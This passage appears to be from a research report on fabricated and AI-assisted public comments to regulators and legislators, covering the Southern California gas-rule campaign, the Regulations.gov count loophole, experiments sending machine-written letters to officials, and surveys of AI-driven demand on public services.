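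The agency's staff became suspicious of the number of emails and then of the emails themselves. One thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. A campaign platform could send messages from one address for people who had agreed to them, so the shared address isn't proof of fraud. To check, the staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and asked whether they had sent a message or authorised someone else to send one. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

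#### What five replies can show

Three out of five is 60%, but five replies are too few to estimate the true share of fabricated emails precisely. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 15% to 95%, or about 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

To estimate the share to within five percentage points, the agency would need

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

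random replies. Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, 0.05 is the margin of error, and 0.5 is the share that would need the largest sample. Only 1 in 34 people replied to the first check. At that rate, the staff would have to contact about 13,000 people to get 385 replies.

Even 385 replies could give a misleading estimate if people who never sent a message were more likely to answer. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 emails were fabricated, and that 12% of the people named in those replied because they were annoyed, compared with 2% of the genuine senders. The agency would get 24 denials and 16 confirmations, and conclude that 60% of the emails were fabricated instead of 20%. A larger sample would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision. The agency could also underestimate the share of fabricated emails, if people who had never heard of the rules took its email for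 a scam and deleted it.

Without assumptions about the people who did not reply, the check shows only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 messages were sent without the named sender's authorization. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some of those three people may have forgotten clicking a button months earlier. The agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

#### What the firm and the consultant said

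CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that his company offers it to clients for personalising messages. He had earlier told a trade magazine, *Campaigns & Elections*, that the firm contacted over half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, only about one in 25 of them would have needed to send an email to reach 20,000, and those emails would have been assisted rather than fabricated. The three denials suggest that this wasn't true of every email, but it could still be true of most.

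Klink gave two different accounts of how much the emails mattered. In a sponsored article in the same magazine, where a consultant has good reason to exaggerate his influence, he said that the platform had "made the ultimate difference". After the investigation, when he had good reason to play his influence down, he told the Los Angeles Times that the platform was one part of a larger effort, and that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. He said that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns about costs that the agency had explained badly.

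#### The vote and what followed

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Sources inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. The rules would have passed if two members had switched sides, so even a modest influence could have changed the outcome.

But the board was under plenty of other pressure. The federal prosecutor for the region, Bill Essayli, had threatened to sue if it restricted gas appliances. In 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to object, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances. We can't tell from one vote which of these pressures influenced which member. The headline on GovTech's version, that AI-generated comments swayed the decision, therefore goes beyond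 the evidence, both on whether AI generated the comments and on whether they swayed the decision.

The board sent the rules back to a committee and gave no date for reconsidering them. Environmental groups asked California's Attorney General and the Los Angeles District Attorney to investigate possible fraud, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote, after the board's March 2026 meeting. The agency told Planning Magazine (*Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*) that it was looking for safer ways to receive comments, such as verifying that a human had sent each one. The campaign also prompted a state bill, SB 1159, that would let public bodies ignore AI-generated comments.

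#### Similar complaints elsewhere

In North Carolina, CiviClick's software sent emails supporting a gas pipeline. When two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents, those people said they hadn't sent any emails and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign against air-quality rules used Speak4, another platform that advertises its AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who denied sending the comments that carried their names. That is more denials than in Southern California, but the share of people who denied sending comments can't be calculated without knowing how many the reporters asked. In October, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that the oil company Chevron gave $150,000 to a Bay Area group that critics accused of using AI to fight a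 heat-pump rule. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

The same month, New Mexico's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, raised concerns about a "substantial share" of the comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre (Bowling, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise*, 2026). An Albuquerque resident had written to the state to say that someone had submitted comments supporting the permit in her name without her knowledge. The state's environment department had already changed its comment website in August after similar reports (KSFR, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*, 2026).

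### The counter on Regulations.gov

Federal agencies in the United States collect most of their public comments through one website, Regulations.gov. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the total it displayed with a single comment. As Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, when a user attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, how many. The user could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the public count.

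The site asked how many comments each submission represented, because an organisation might attach a petition with thousands of signatures, but it did not check the number. In the best-known case, the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants, and reporters cited half a million comments as a sign of public interest. Nobody has established who entered the numbers behind that total.

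Marcum and Haddad discovered the flaw by entering a large number on a Bureau of Land Management proposal. By the next day, the proposal's comment count had risen from 310 to over a million. They published their result in July 2026.

The site showed 496,606 comments received on the grants proposal but only 164,654 posted, so about two-thirds of the reported total had no matching public comment. Marcum and Haddad treat the lower figure as roughly the true count. Some of the difference could in principle come from real petitions, or from comments that the agency received but didn't post, so two-thirds is better read as an upper limit on the share that was false.

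To see whether the problem was widespread, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most rules, the number of comments received was close to the number posted, but for a few the two were very different. A maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft, which would usually draw a handful of comments, had 656,575 received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties had 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated these figures, but they can't think of another explanation.

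The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones, so a large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted isn't always suspicious. For its rule on which waters federal law protects, the agency received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095. Of the posted records, 47 each stood for a mass comment campaign.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad worked out the date from archived copies of the site's code. A copy saved shortly after noon that day had the question, and one saved about three hours later didn't. The agency also relabelled the count to make clear that it includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, so the proposal that Marcum and Haddad used for their test still shows a count of more than a million.

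### Organised interests and authorised agents

James could demand internal documents, and the broadband campaign is the only one of the four where an investigator established who paid for the fakes. The vaping responses and the Southern California emails also look like the work of organised interests, but nobody knows who sent the vaping responses, and Klink hasn't named his client. The net neutrality case is a good reason for caution, because anyone who saw over seven million comments on one side would have suspected a wealthy backer, but a student sent them without one.

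AI plays a smaller part in these cases than the headlines suggest. The net neutrality fakes came years before ChatGPT, the vaping bots wrote nothing, Clevinger denies that AI wrote the emails to the air-quality board, and the Regulations.gov counter needed only a number. Comments were already easy to fake. Language models mainly make the fakes harder to detect, because they can vary the wording and avoid blunders like thanking an official for opposing his own rule. Asking the people named whether they sent the comments would still expose fakes that use real identities, provided that enough of them reply.

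That check could also fail when an agent is honest. If the porter gave her agent a standing permission in January and it commented on the buses in June, she might truthfully tell an official in September that she knew nothing about the letter. This could happen quite often, since very few Habermolt users revised what their agents had posted. The air-quality staff were right to ask whether people had authorised somebody else to write, but people can forget giving permission too. If the agent kept a dated record of the permission, the porter and the official could both check it.

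The change that ended the inflated counts also disadvantages honest representatives. A residents' association whose agent speaks for 400 members can still attach their names, but it can no longer enter the number on the site. Its submission presumably adds one to the total, while 400 separate agents would add 400. If officials or reporters go by the total, associations have a reason to flood the site with individual comments, even though one well-argued submission would be easier to read.

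None of the four cases involved agents that citizens had knowingly set up to speak for them. The closest example in this coverage is a British service mentioned by Planning Magazine. A resident registers an objection to housing projects, and the service automatically sends it to every project under review. Residents would be delegating these messages to the service, but one who dislikes tower blocks might unknowingly object to a row of cottages. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing the service's letters with what its users wanted, which people investigating forged names have no reason to do.

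## Studies of how officials treat mass and machine-written messages

Investigators in the case reports could often show that messages were fake, but could seldom tell whether the messages had influenced anyone. Two early experiments tested whether machine-written messages could pass as human-written. A larger body of research, much of it older than ChatGPT, examines how officials treat mass mail of any kind.

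### Emails to 7,000 state legislators

*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, about five each. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote similar ones. A program sent both kinds under invented names.

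Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The reply rates were almost identical for emails about gun control and health. On education, the GPT-3 emails got a slightly higher reply rate, though chance could explain the difference. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four percentage points lower. If half the emails were of each kind, the roughly 16,200 GPT-3 emails got about 300 fewer replies than the human-written ones.

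The small gap shows that offices seldom handled the two kinds differently, but they may still have noticed a difference. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) describes a machine-written email from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. The legislator who received it spotted the mistake but still replied, asking whether Rebecca was really her name and requesting a meeting. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because more than 80% of the students' letters also went unanswered.

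Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that some legislators said afterwards that they look for local details. Others have districts so small that they can spot a fake from the name. These checks work against invented constituents. They wouldn't, and shouldn't, stop a letter from the porter's agent, which would carry her real name and mention her bus stop.

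### A thousand comments on Medicaid

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a plan to change Medicaid in Idaho. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he did it. He trained the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 on 18,896 comments from earlier consultations and used it to produce 179,034 different comments on the Idaho plan. He read about 2,000 of them, chose the 1,001 that made the most sense, and had a program submit them over four days. They made up 55% of the comments the agency received. The website seems to have blocked his laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

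Weiss then paid people online to judge whether comments came from a bot or a human. The 108 who passed a screening test were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. But they weren't officials, who would know the subject, and Weiss had already discarded the half of the model's output that was easiest to detect. Output from current models would hardly need that filtering.

Some of the comments described invented experiences. One claimed to be from a social worker with over 35 years' experience, whose clients had no transport or internet access. Such testimony is worthless unless a real person witnessed what it describes, whereas an argument can be judged without knowing who made it.

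### Deceiving officials for research

Both experiments took up officials' time without their consent. Daniel Linville, a West Virginia legislator, complained that he couldn't get the Cornell researchers to answer his questions about faking constituents. *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), the column in The Intermountain that reports his complaint, calls the legislators victims and notes that many have day jobs and little or no staff. By the Cornell experiment's figures, legislators sent about 5,300 replies to people who didn't exist. That averages less than one per legislator, but at five minutes each, the replies would have taken about 440 hours that might otherwise have gone to real constituents.

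The defence for not telling legislators about the test is that they would have read their mail differently if they had known. Researchers have long used invented constituents to find out whether politicians ignore ethnic minorities, and the university gave this design an extra ethics review. Kreps and Kriner also contacted some legislators afterwards to explain the experiment. Weiss went further. He put a code in every comment, withdrew them all when the consultation closed, and gave the agency a list of them. Anyone who repeats the experiment on legislators could at least tell every recipient about it afterwards.

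### What agencies do with mass campaigns

A message that passes as human may still have no effect. In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency cited campaigns less often than other comments. Its final rules generally didn't match the changes commenters had asked for, especially those requested by campaigns.

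GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) gives figures from an earlier stage of the same research. It compares mass comment campaigns with comments from companies and other organisations, not with letters from individuals.

| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged by the agency | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references | 3 | 14 |
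| Match between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

Each campaign in the table is a whole batch of letters. The agency referred to a batch about a fifth as often as to a single organisation's submission. Batches averaged 10,487 letters, though half had 408 or fewer.

The last row is harder to interpret because campaigns mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines, which may be easier to grant. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, likewise found that requests to clarify the wording led to changes more than half the time, while requests for substantive changes did so significantly less often.

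Mass campaigns and technical comments also often come from the same organisations. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord notes in *Policy Influence* that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long submissions and a digital team that collects form letters. He therefore studied whether whole coalitions got what they wanted, and found little evidence that public pressure helped them directly. But members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better, so mass campaigns may help indirectly by drawing in legislators. Even so, legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, which run few of these campaigns.

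The largest recent study suggests that agencies do use specific comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies with the agencies' responses and final rules. It linked about 18% of the comments to a response. Among comments matched to a provision that an agency had added, 26% contained wording that the agency adopted, compared with 11% for provisions it had modified. The 26% and 11% figures exclude comments that matched no change, and an agency may have taken the same words from somebody else.

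Spangher and colleagues also had five models comment on 558 proposals. The models imitated people's style far better than their substance. Only 18% to 30% of their points matched one that a real commenter had made. GPT-5-mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people, and it seldom argued from experience. The models hadn't interviewed anybody, and newer ones may do better. Still, an agent that comments without asking the citizen it represents anything is likely to politely request amendments and leave out information that would be new to the agency.

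Scholars disagree about whether agencies are right to discount identical comments. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that 50,000 identical submissions usually add nothing beyond what one provides. The Center for Progressive Reform objects that nobody dismisses the comments companies pay professionals to draft, so borrowed wording shouldn't count against a citizen whose views it expresses.

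### What congressional staff say about their mail

Legislators' offices also discount copies, though no court reviews how they handle their mail. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises these offices, surveyed and interviewed more than 300 staff in 2005. In *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, it reported that 44% thought individual letters sent by post would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, while only 3% said the same of identical form letters. Half the staff believed that form messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or consent, and another quarter weren't sure.

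Staff also say they lack the kind of detail a good agent could supply. In the surveys behind the foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 79% said a constituent's personal story about a bill would be helpful, but only 18% often received one.

Senior and junior congressional staff give different accounts of how much constituents' mail matters. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior staff in 2016 and interviewed some of them the next year. Over 80% rated constituents' opinions or messages as very important to the advice they gave, and interviewees said that tallies of letters often informed recommendations on how to vote. Yet 91% of those surveyed underestimated how many of their own constituents supported background checks on gun sales. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* surveyed 26 offices, where the junior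 staff who log the messages described most of them as uninformed, badly timed or irrelevant. The junior staff are probably the better source on what happens to an ordinary email, because senior staff have an obvious reason to say that they listen.

### When a cheap letter no longer looks cheap

An office can tell from identical wording that a letter took its sender a few seconds. With AI, a campaign can give every supporter a different letter, so this sign disappears.

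Suppose an office receives 100 letters that people wrote themselves and 900 form letters from a campaign. It gives each personal letter a weight of 1 and each form letter 0.1.

| | Weight of a personal letter | Weight of a campaign letter | Campaign's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign letters are identical | 1 | 0.1 | 90 of 190 |
| All letters differ and the office suspects nothing | 1 | 1 | 900 of 1,000 |
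| All letters differ and the office knows the mix | 0.19 | 0.19 | 171 of 190 |

In the last row, the office can't tell the letters apart, so it gives each one the average weight of (100 × 1 + 900 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.19. The mail's total influence returns to its old level of 190, but people who wrote their own letters have lost four-fifths of their weight, and the campaign's total weight has nearly doubled. The office's suspicion limits the campaign's gain but doesn't reverse it, unless the office stops paying attention to letters altogether.

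The legislators' experiment resembles the second row, since offices in 2020 treated machine-written emails almost like any others. There is also evidence of a move towards the third row. Before language models could write the letters, staff in the 26 offices already said that electronic messages had lost much of their value once automatic, low-effort advocacy tools arrived. Ohio State University's *Dr. Neblo testifies before Congress this Wednesday*, a summary of testimony from December 2025, describes offices that often struggle to tell which messages reflect genuine opinion.

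On balance, the evidence suggests that mass messages will gain influence temporarily, after which officials will give less weight to written messages in general, with lasting effect. This is more a forecast based on an earlier technology than a measurement. Nobody seems to have repeated the legislators' experiment with a current model or followed the same offices over several years.

Agencies that look for arguments should be less affected, because rewording an argument doesn't add a new one. Rewording does make comments harder to sort, though. Software can easily group identical letters, but someone has to read varied ones, or trust a model to read them, before the agency knows they all make the same point.

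Legislators can turn to contact that still takes effort. In three surveys between 2004 and 2015, at least 94% of congressional staff said that visits from constituents would influence an undecided member. Kriner expects legislators to rely more on opinion polls and town meetings. A poll might reach the porter, but she would miss a town meeting because she would be asleep.

### Detecting and declaring AI

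Offices could try to use software that detects AI text to tell which messages people wrote themselves. Kreps and Kriner reported in 2023 that the best detectors were nearly 90% accurate. If a detector is right 90% of the time about both kinds of text, and 1,000 of 10,000 comments are machine-written, it will flag 900 of those and 900 of the 9,000 human ones. Half of the comments it flags will therefore be human-written.

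According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), AI-text detectors can wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others, and paraphrasing or translation can defeat them. Congressional offices may not be allowed to run letters through a detector. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an aide said staff still aren't supposed to put constituents' data into AI, though he wasn't sure of all the rules. Even a perfect detector would flag the porter's letter along with the fabricated ones, since her agent also wrote it with a model.

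A more basic problem with asking senders to declare their use of AI is that few people do. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) detected AI in 7.6% of text samples from American candidates and found almost no disclosure. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found little sign that people follow the guidelines on declaring AI in parliamentary work. Citizens are unlikely to disclose their use of AI more often than politicians do.

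It is also unclear how officials would react to a declaration. The closest evidence comes from the public. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some were told an expert AI had written it, some were told a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments raised support by almost 10 points out of 100, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

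Those readers were judging an argument on a subject where few people have firm views. A regulator checking a claim about costs has a similar task and might care just as little who wrote it. But a legislator also reads a letter as a sign of how strongly a constituent feels, and a label saying AI wrote it could make that sign much weaker.

### From a reply to a decision

A reply is weak evidence of influence. Staff in the 26 offices described their replies as thank-you letters that explain the member's position, and an office can send one without the member hearing about it. Kreps and Kriner's emails also reached each legislator a few at a time and on different issues, so their study doesn't show what effect a thousand varied letters about one bill would have.

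The rulemaking studies come closer to policy, but agencies must justify their decisions in a written record that a court can review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Judge-Lord quotes, told campaigners that a rough count might indicate public interest but that it had to base its decision on the facts and the law. Agency staff can set aside ten thousand copies of a message without risking their jobs. Politicians on a local board are freer to respond to numbers, as some may have done when Southern California's air-quality board rejected the gas-appliance rules. A councillor with a majority of 200 may hesitate to ignore even fifty messages, because the senders' votes could matter at the next election.

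## Surveys of AI-driven demand on public bodies

Officials can give little weight to a letter that was easy to write, but somebody still has to open it, log it and often answer it. Public bodies in several countries now blame AI for adding to this work. Schmitz and colleagues published the broadest evidence in August 2026, a collection of 84 cases in which demand on a government service had changed and a credible source attributed the change to AI.

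### How the researchers found 84 cases

They searched 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Japan and the United States, and covered the same 13 areas of government in each. Ten areas were services such as health, benefits and the courts. The other three were public participation, complaints to regulators, and access to information. For each country and area, a language model with web search proposed services that AI might be flooding, which produced 2,288 candidates. Models then researched nearly all of these, and a case entered the collection only if it met three conditions:

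1. AI could plausibly make the service easier to use in some specific way, such as by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Demand had changed in a way that fits this explanation.
3. The public body itself, or a reputable outside source such as an established news outlet, attributed the change to AI.

The third condition excluded the most candidates. The 84 that passed come from 11 of the 12 countries. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26.

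Courts and legal services account for 19 cases. Participation, regulatory complaints and access to information together account for about 23 cases, or 27% of the collection, and ten of those are regulatory complaints. Political advocacy is therefore a small part of the evidence. Most of the evidence concerns people seeking money, a ruling or a service for themselves.

### More requests and longer ones

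Schmitz and colleagues call a rise in the number of requests quantitative flooding and a rise in their complexity qualitative flooding. They found quantitative flooding in 50 cases (60%) and qualitative flooding in 76 (90%). Both occurred in 42 cases, so 34 had only qualitative flooding and 8 had only quantitative flooding. In an extreme example, some submissions to a German social court ran to over 4,000 pages.

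A public body's workload is the number of requests it receives multiplied by the average time each one takes. If a council receives 20% more objections and each takes twice as long to assess, its workload grows to 2.4 times what it was, but counting objections would reveal only the 20% increase.

In 87% of the cases, which are assisted messages, people used a language model to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort and then handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can search the web, so "agentic flooding" at present mostly means people pasting in text from a chatbot.

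### Demand that was always there

Many people who are entitled to something from government never ask for it. Researchers in public administration group the obstacles into learning costs, such as finding out that a service exists; compliance costs, such as completing the forms; and psychological costs, such as the stress of explaining a problem to one official after another. An agent can reduce all three by watching for opportunities, writing the text and following up on replies.

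In the simplest model, someone applies when the chance of success multiplied by the value of succeeding is greater than the cost of applying. Suppose a successful appeal against a council tax band would save a householder £150, and writing it would take an evening that she values at £30. She should appeal only if her chance of winning is better than one in five. A columnist for Computer Weekly put the cost of having an AI agent make such an appeal at about 12p, and at that price a chance of one in 1,250 is enough. The lower cost brings in people with good cases who never had the time, along with people who have almost no case.

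Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states ration demand through processes that are hard to use, sometimes deliberately. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a rise in claims from people who were already entitled would push spending over budget.

The effect predates chatbots. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, presumably because residents had been noticing problems such as potholes without reporting them.

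The model fits politics less well. By Olson's reasoning, if speaking up takes almost any effort, people will stay silent about an interest they share with many others. There may therefore be much suppressed demand, but nobody has much personal incentive to act on it. Schmitz and colleagues expect the highest near-term risk at services that combine complicated applications with a financial reward, such as tax offices and courts.

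### Four political channels

Schmitz and colleagues present ten cases as illustrations, and classify all four that concern consultations or elections as rises in both number and complexity.

German authorities invite public comments when they assess the environmental impact of a large project, such as a motorway. The comments are free text, often with no length limit, so a resident with a chatbot can now raise technical and legal objections that used to require a consultant. Officials have to work out which objections are sound.

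In England, councils consult residents on the local plan, which sets out where homes and businesses may be built. They consult once while preparing the plan and again before sending the final draft to an independent inspector. Processing the responses can take a lot of work even without AI. Winchester received nearly 5,000 comments on over 140 policies, according to Digital Planning Directory, which does not attribute the number to AI. In three consultations around Cambridge, planners took over 60 hours to log and summarise 320 submissions, according to Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes*. That is about 11 minutes each, and at the same rate Winchester's comments would take one planner around 25 weeks.

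AI could lengthen those 11 minutes as well as add to the 5,000. LandTech's *Strengthening Local Plan Engagement in an Era of AI Objection* warns that objections written with AI may cite planning policies or court cases that are irrelevant or don't exist. LandTech sells software for the property industry, and some of its customers would like fewer objections, but the problem is real. A planner can dismiss a bare complaint about traffic faster than a paragraph that cites three judgments, because someone has to look up the judgments.

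In Japan, the surge came in consultations on the Strategic Energy Plan, which sets national policy on divisive subjects such as nuclear power. Officials dismissed some of the responses in batches, as did those handling the German environmental comments.

In many American states, a citizen can challenge another person's right to be on the electoral roll, and officials then have to look into it. Schmitz and colleagues list mass challenges among the few organised hostile campaigns in their collection. Unlike a bad planning objection, which wastes an official's time, a bad challenge can cause a third person to lose their registration. Such campaigns don't depend on language models. In December 2020 the activist group True the Vote challenged more than 364,000 voters in Georgia by matching lists of names and addresses.

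### British MPs' offices and councils

In *The Slop Gap*, Claudia Davey (2026), who worked in an MP's office for 18 months, describes a growing number of campaign emails. Constituents can send one in less than a minute, but the office needs hours to answer them. She blames AI for much of the growth in correspondence, but her main example is the click-to-send form letter, which already worked well before chatbots.

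Such accounts are hard to check against figures. Lilly (2026) explains in *Casework Crisis* that MPs' offices operate like 650 small businesses, and nobody has the job of collecting their data. The government does count the letters it receives from MPs and peers, and Watts (2026) gives the totals in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports a count of the written questions that MPs and peers put to ministers.

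| Figure | Basis | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Half of one office's emails contain AI text (Davey) | One staff member's estimate | AI |
| Emails to MPs doubled in a year (Davey) | Estimates by staff in a 2026 survey | AI |
| One MP's new cases rose from 40 a month in 2017 to 150 (Lilly) | The MP's own account | Covid |
| Letters from MPs and peers to government fell from 206,515 in 2023 to 181,927 in 2025 (Watts) | Official count | None |
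| Written parliamentary questions doubled between 2024 and 2025 (The Spectator) | Count | AI, according to Commons clerks |

The two figures that most directly support the claim that constituents are sending a flood of AI emails are both estimates. People are poor at recognising AI text, and overworked staff may well overestimate how fast their inbox is growing. Hollie Wickens, who works for a Labour MP, told Lilly that an office might have expected about 1,000 emails a month in the late 2010s and that her current office can receive twice that, which is also a doubling, but over several years.

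The staff survey shows that MPs' offices are struggling. Of the 627 people who responded, 64% had difficulty meeting the demands of the job on time, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* (2026). Estelle Warhurst, a member of the group that ran the survey, traced the pressure to 10 to 15 years of cuts in other services. Such cuts could increase casework even without AI, since a constituent whose local advice centre has closed may write to her MP instead. Nearly two decades ago, the body that reviewed MPs' pay was already warning that casework seemed to be growing inexorably.

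The official count of letters fell by 12% between 2023 and 2025, which counts against the view that AI is greatly increasing demand on every part of the system. But the fall doesn't show that the volume of email to MPs is stable, because their offices answer many emails themselves and have little reason to forward campaign messages to ministers.

The doubling of parliamentary questions is a count, but it covers questions from MPs and peers rather than correspondence from citizens. The comparison also starts from 2024, when the general election closed Parliament for more than six weeks. Questions would probably have risen in 2025 anyway, though hardly by that much.

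In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, Worthy, a political scientist at Birkbeck, University of London, drew on surveys in 2025 and 2026 of council officers who handle freedom of information requests. He concluded that relatively few people use AI to write these requests, but that those who do add strain to a system already under pressure. By contrast, TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes a surge in the number and length of complaints to British public bodies, which many staff blame on chatbots. It relies on general impressions, so Worthy's surveys are the better guide, at least for information requests.

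### How many comments American agencies normally receive

Identifying a surge in public comments requires knowing the normal volume. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) measures this for Regulations.gov using 62,432 dockets, the files that hold the documents and comments for each proposed rule. These dockets contained 19.77 million published comments, an average of about 317 each.

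Most comments go to a small number of proposals, though, so hardly any docket receives the average number. For example, out of 10,000 dockets, 1,000 might receive more than 100 comments, 100 more than 1,000, ten more than 10,000 and one more than 100,000. That last docket would receive more comments than thousands of the smallest combined. This pattern is called a power law, and Marcum and Paine found that the real counts roughly follow one, although the fit is poor in recent years. The data don't include the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 net neutrality docket, because the commission runs a separate comment system. That docket received over 22 million comments, most of them fake, which is more than the total published across all 62,432 dockets in the data.

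Published comments averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The early figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the site gradually, but the sixfold rise between the first two periods came years before ChatGPT's release. The second rise, of more than fivefold, is based on a ten-year average, and only the last three of those years came after the release. The growth came from very large responses becoming more common, not from agencies opening more dockets.

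Even now, few proposals attract 100,000 comments, but two recently did. One was the grants proposal with the inflated counter, which passed that mark even without the false entries. The other was a Census Bureau proposal to exclude undocumented immigrants from the population figures used to allocate seats in Congress. Earlier versions of both rules were dull and drew few comments. The new versions were far more controversial, which could explain the response without AI.

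A single controversial proposal can sharply increase the total number of comments in a year. An effect of AI would be easier to see in proposals that usually attract little attention, for example if those that used to receive ten comments began to receive thirty.

### How far the surges can be blamed on AI

Schmitz and colleagues say that their method supports no causal or statistical claims. They looked for services where demand had surged and somebody blamed AI, so they have no comparison group of similar services that AI couldn't have affected. The 84 services they accepted out of 2,288 candidates also don't show what share of services AI is flooding, because a model suggested the candidates and a rejected service may have been flooded without any official mentioning it. A joint project of the Hertie School, where Schmitz works, and the Dutch research organisation TNO is now collecting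 more examples. TNO's *When AI floods government services* invites people who have experienced flooding to describe it, which will produce a longer list that still can't support causal or statistical claims.

Timing is weak evidence too. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures for demand over time, and some of the rises that the researchers plot began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Other rises coincided with events that could also explain them. Complaints to England's housing ombudsman grew from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *AI agents are swamping government services with their requests* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian). But in the month of ChatGPT's release, a coroner ruled that mould in a housing association flat had killed a two-year-old boy, Awaab Ishak. The case became a national scandal and led to new laws on social housing. Tenants had good reason to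 complain more, and chatbots may have helped them do it.

The collection also over-represents noticeable AI text. An official who receives a 40-page complaint full of legal citations from someone who used to write two lines will suspect a chatbot, but a tick-box form looks the same whether an agent or a person filled it in. The 87% figure for easily produced text may therefore partly reflect what officials can see, and the lack of visible autonomous agents is only weak evidence that people aren't using them.

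Models did most of the research, using only English prompts, and the computing cost about $200. Schmitz reviewed the results and followed the reviewing model's recommendation, usually to reject the candidate case, 98% of the time. No second person coded the cases independently, so the division into number and complexity depends largely on one researcher's judgement.

Schmitz and colleagues defend their reading by arguing that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. This is a fair point, but the officials aren't fully independent. They read similar news, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog that may also come from understaffing. People will diagnose agentic flooding more readily as they hear more about it, and Davey already uses the term for MPs' inboxes.

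Growing complexity in submissions is stronger evidence of AI's effect than growing numbers. A recession or a scandal can double the number of complaints, but it wouldn't explain why thousands of people without legal training now write like lawyers. AI has very likely made many submissions longer and more legalistic, but how much it has added to their number is unknown.

A stronger study would compare free-text complaints with requests made on a short fixed form to the same body. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release, the complaints rose by 50% and the form requests by 35%. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the extra 15 percentage points would be a rough estimate of how much AI increased complaints by making text easier to write. It would miss any increase that AI caused in both, for instance by making more people aware of the service. Schmitz and colleagues also suggest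 asking citizens whether they used AI, which nobody seems to have done for a political consultation.

### Strain so far, and why some of it is welcome

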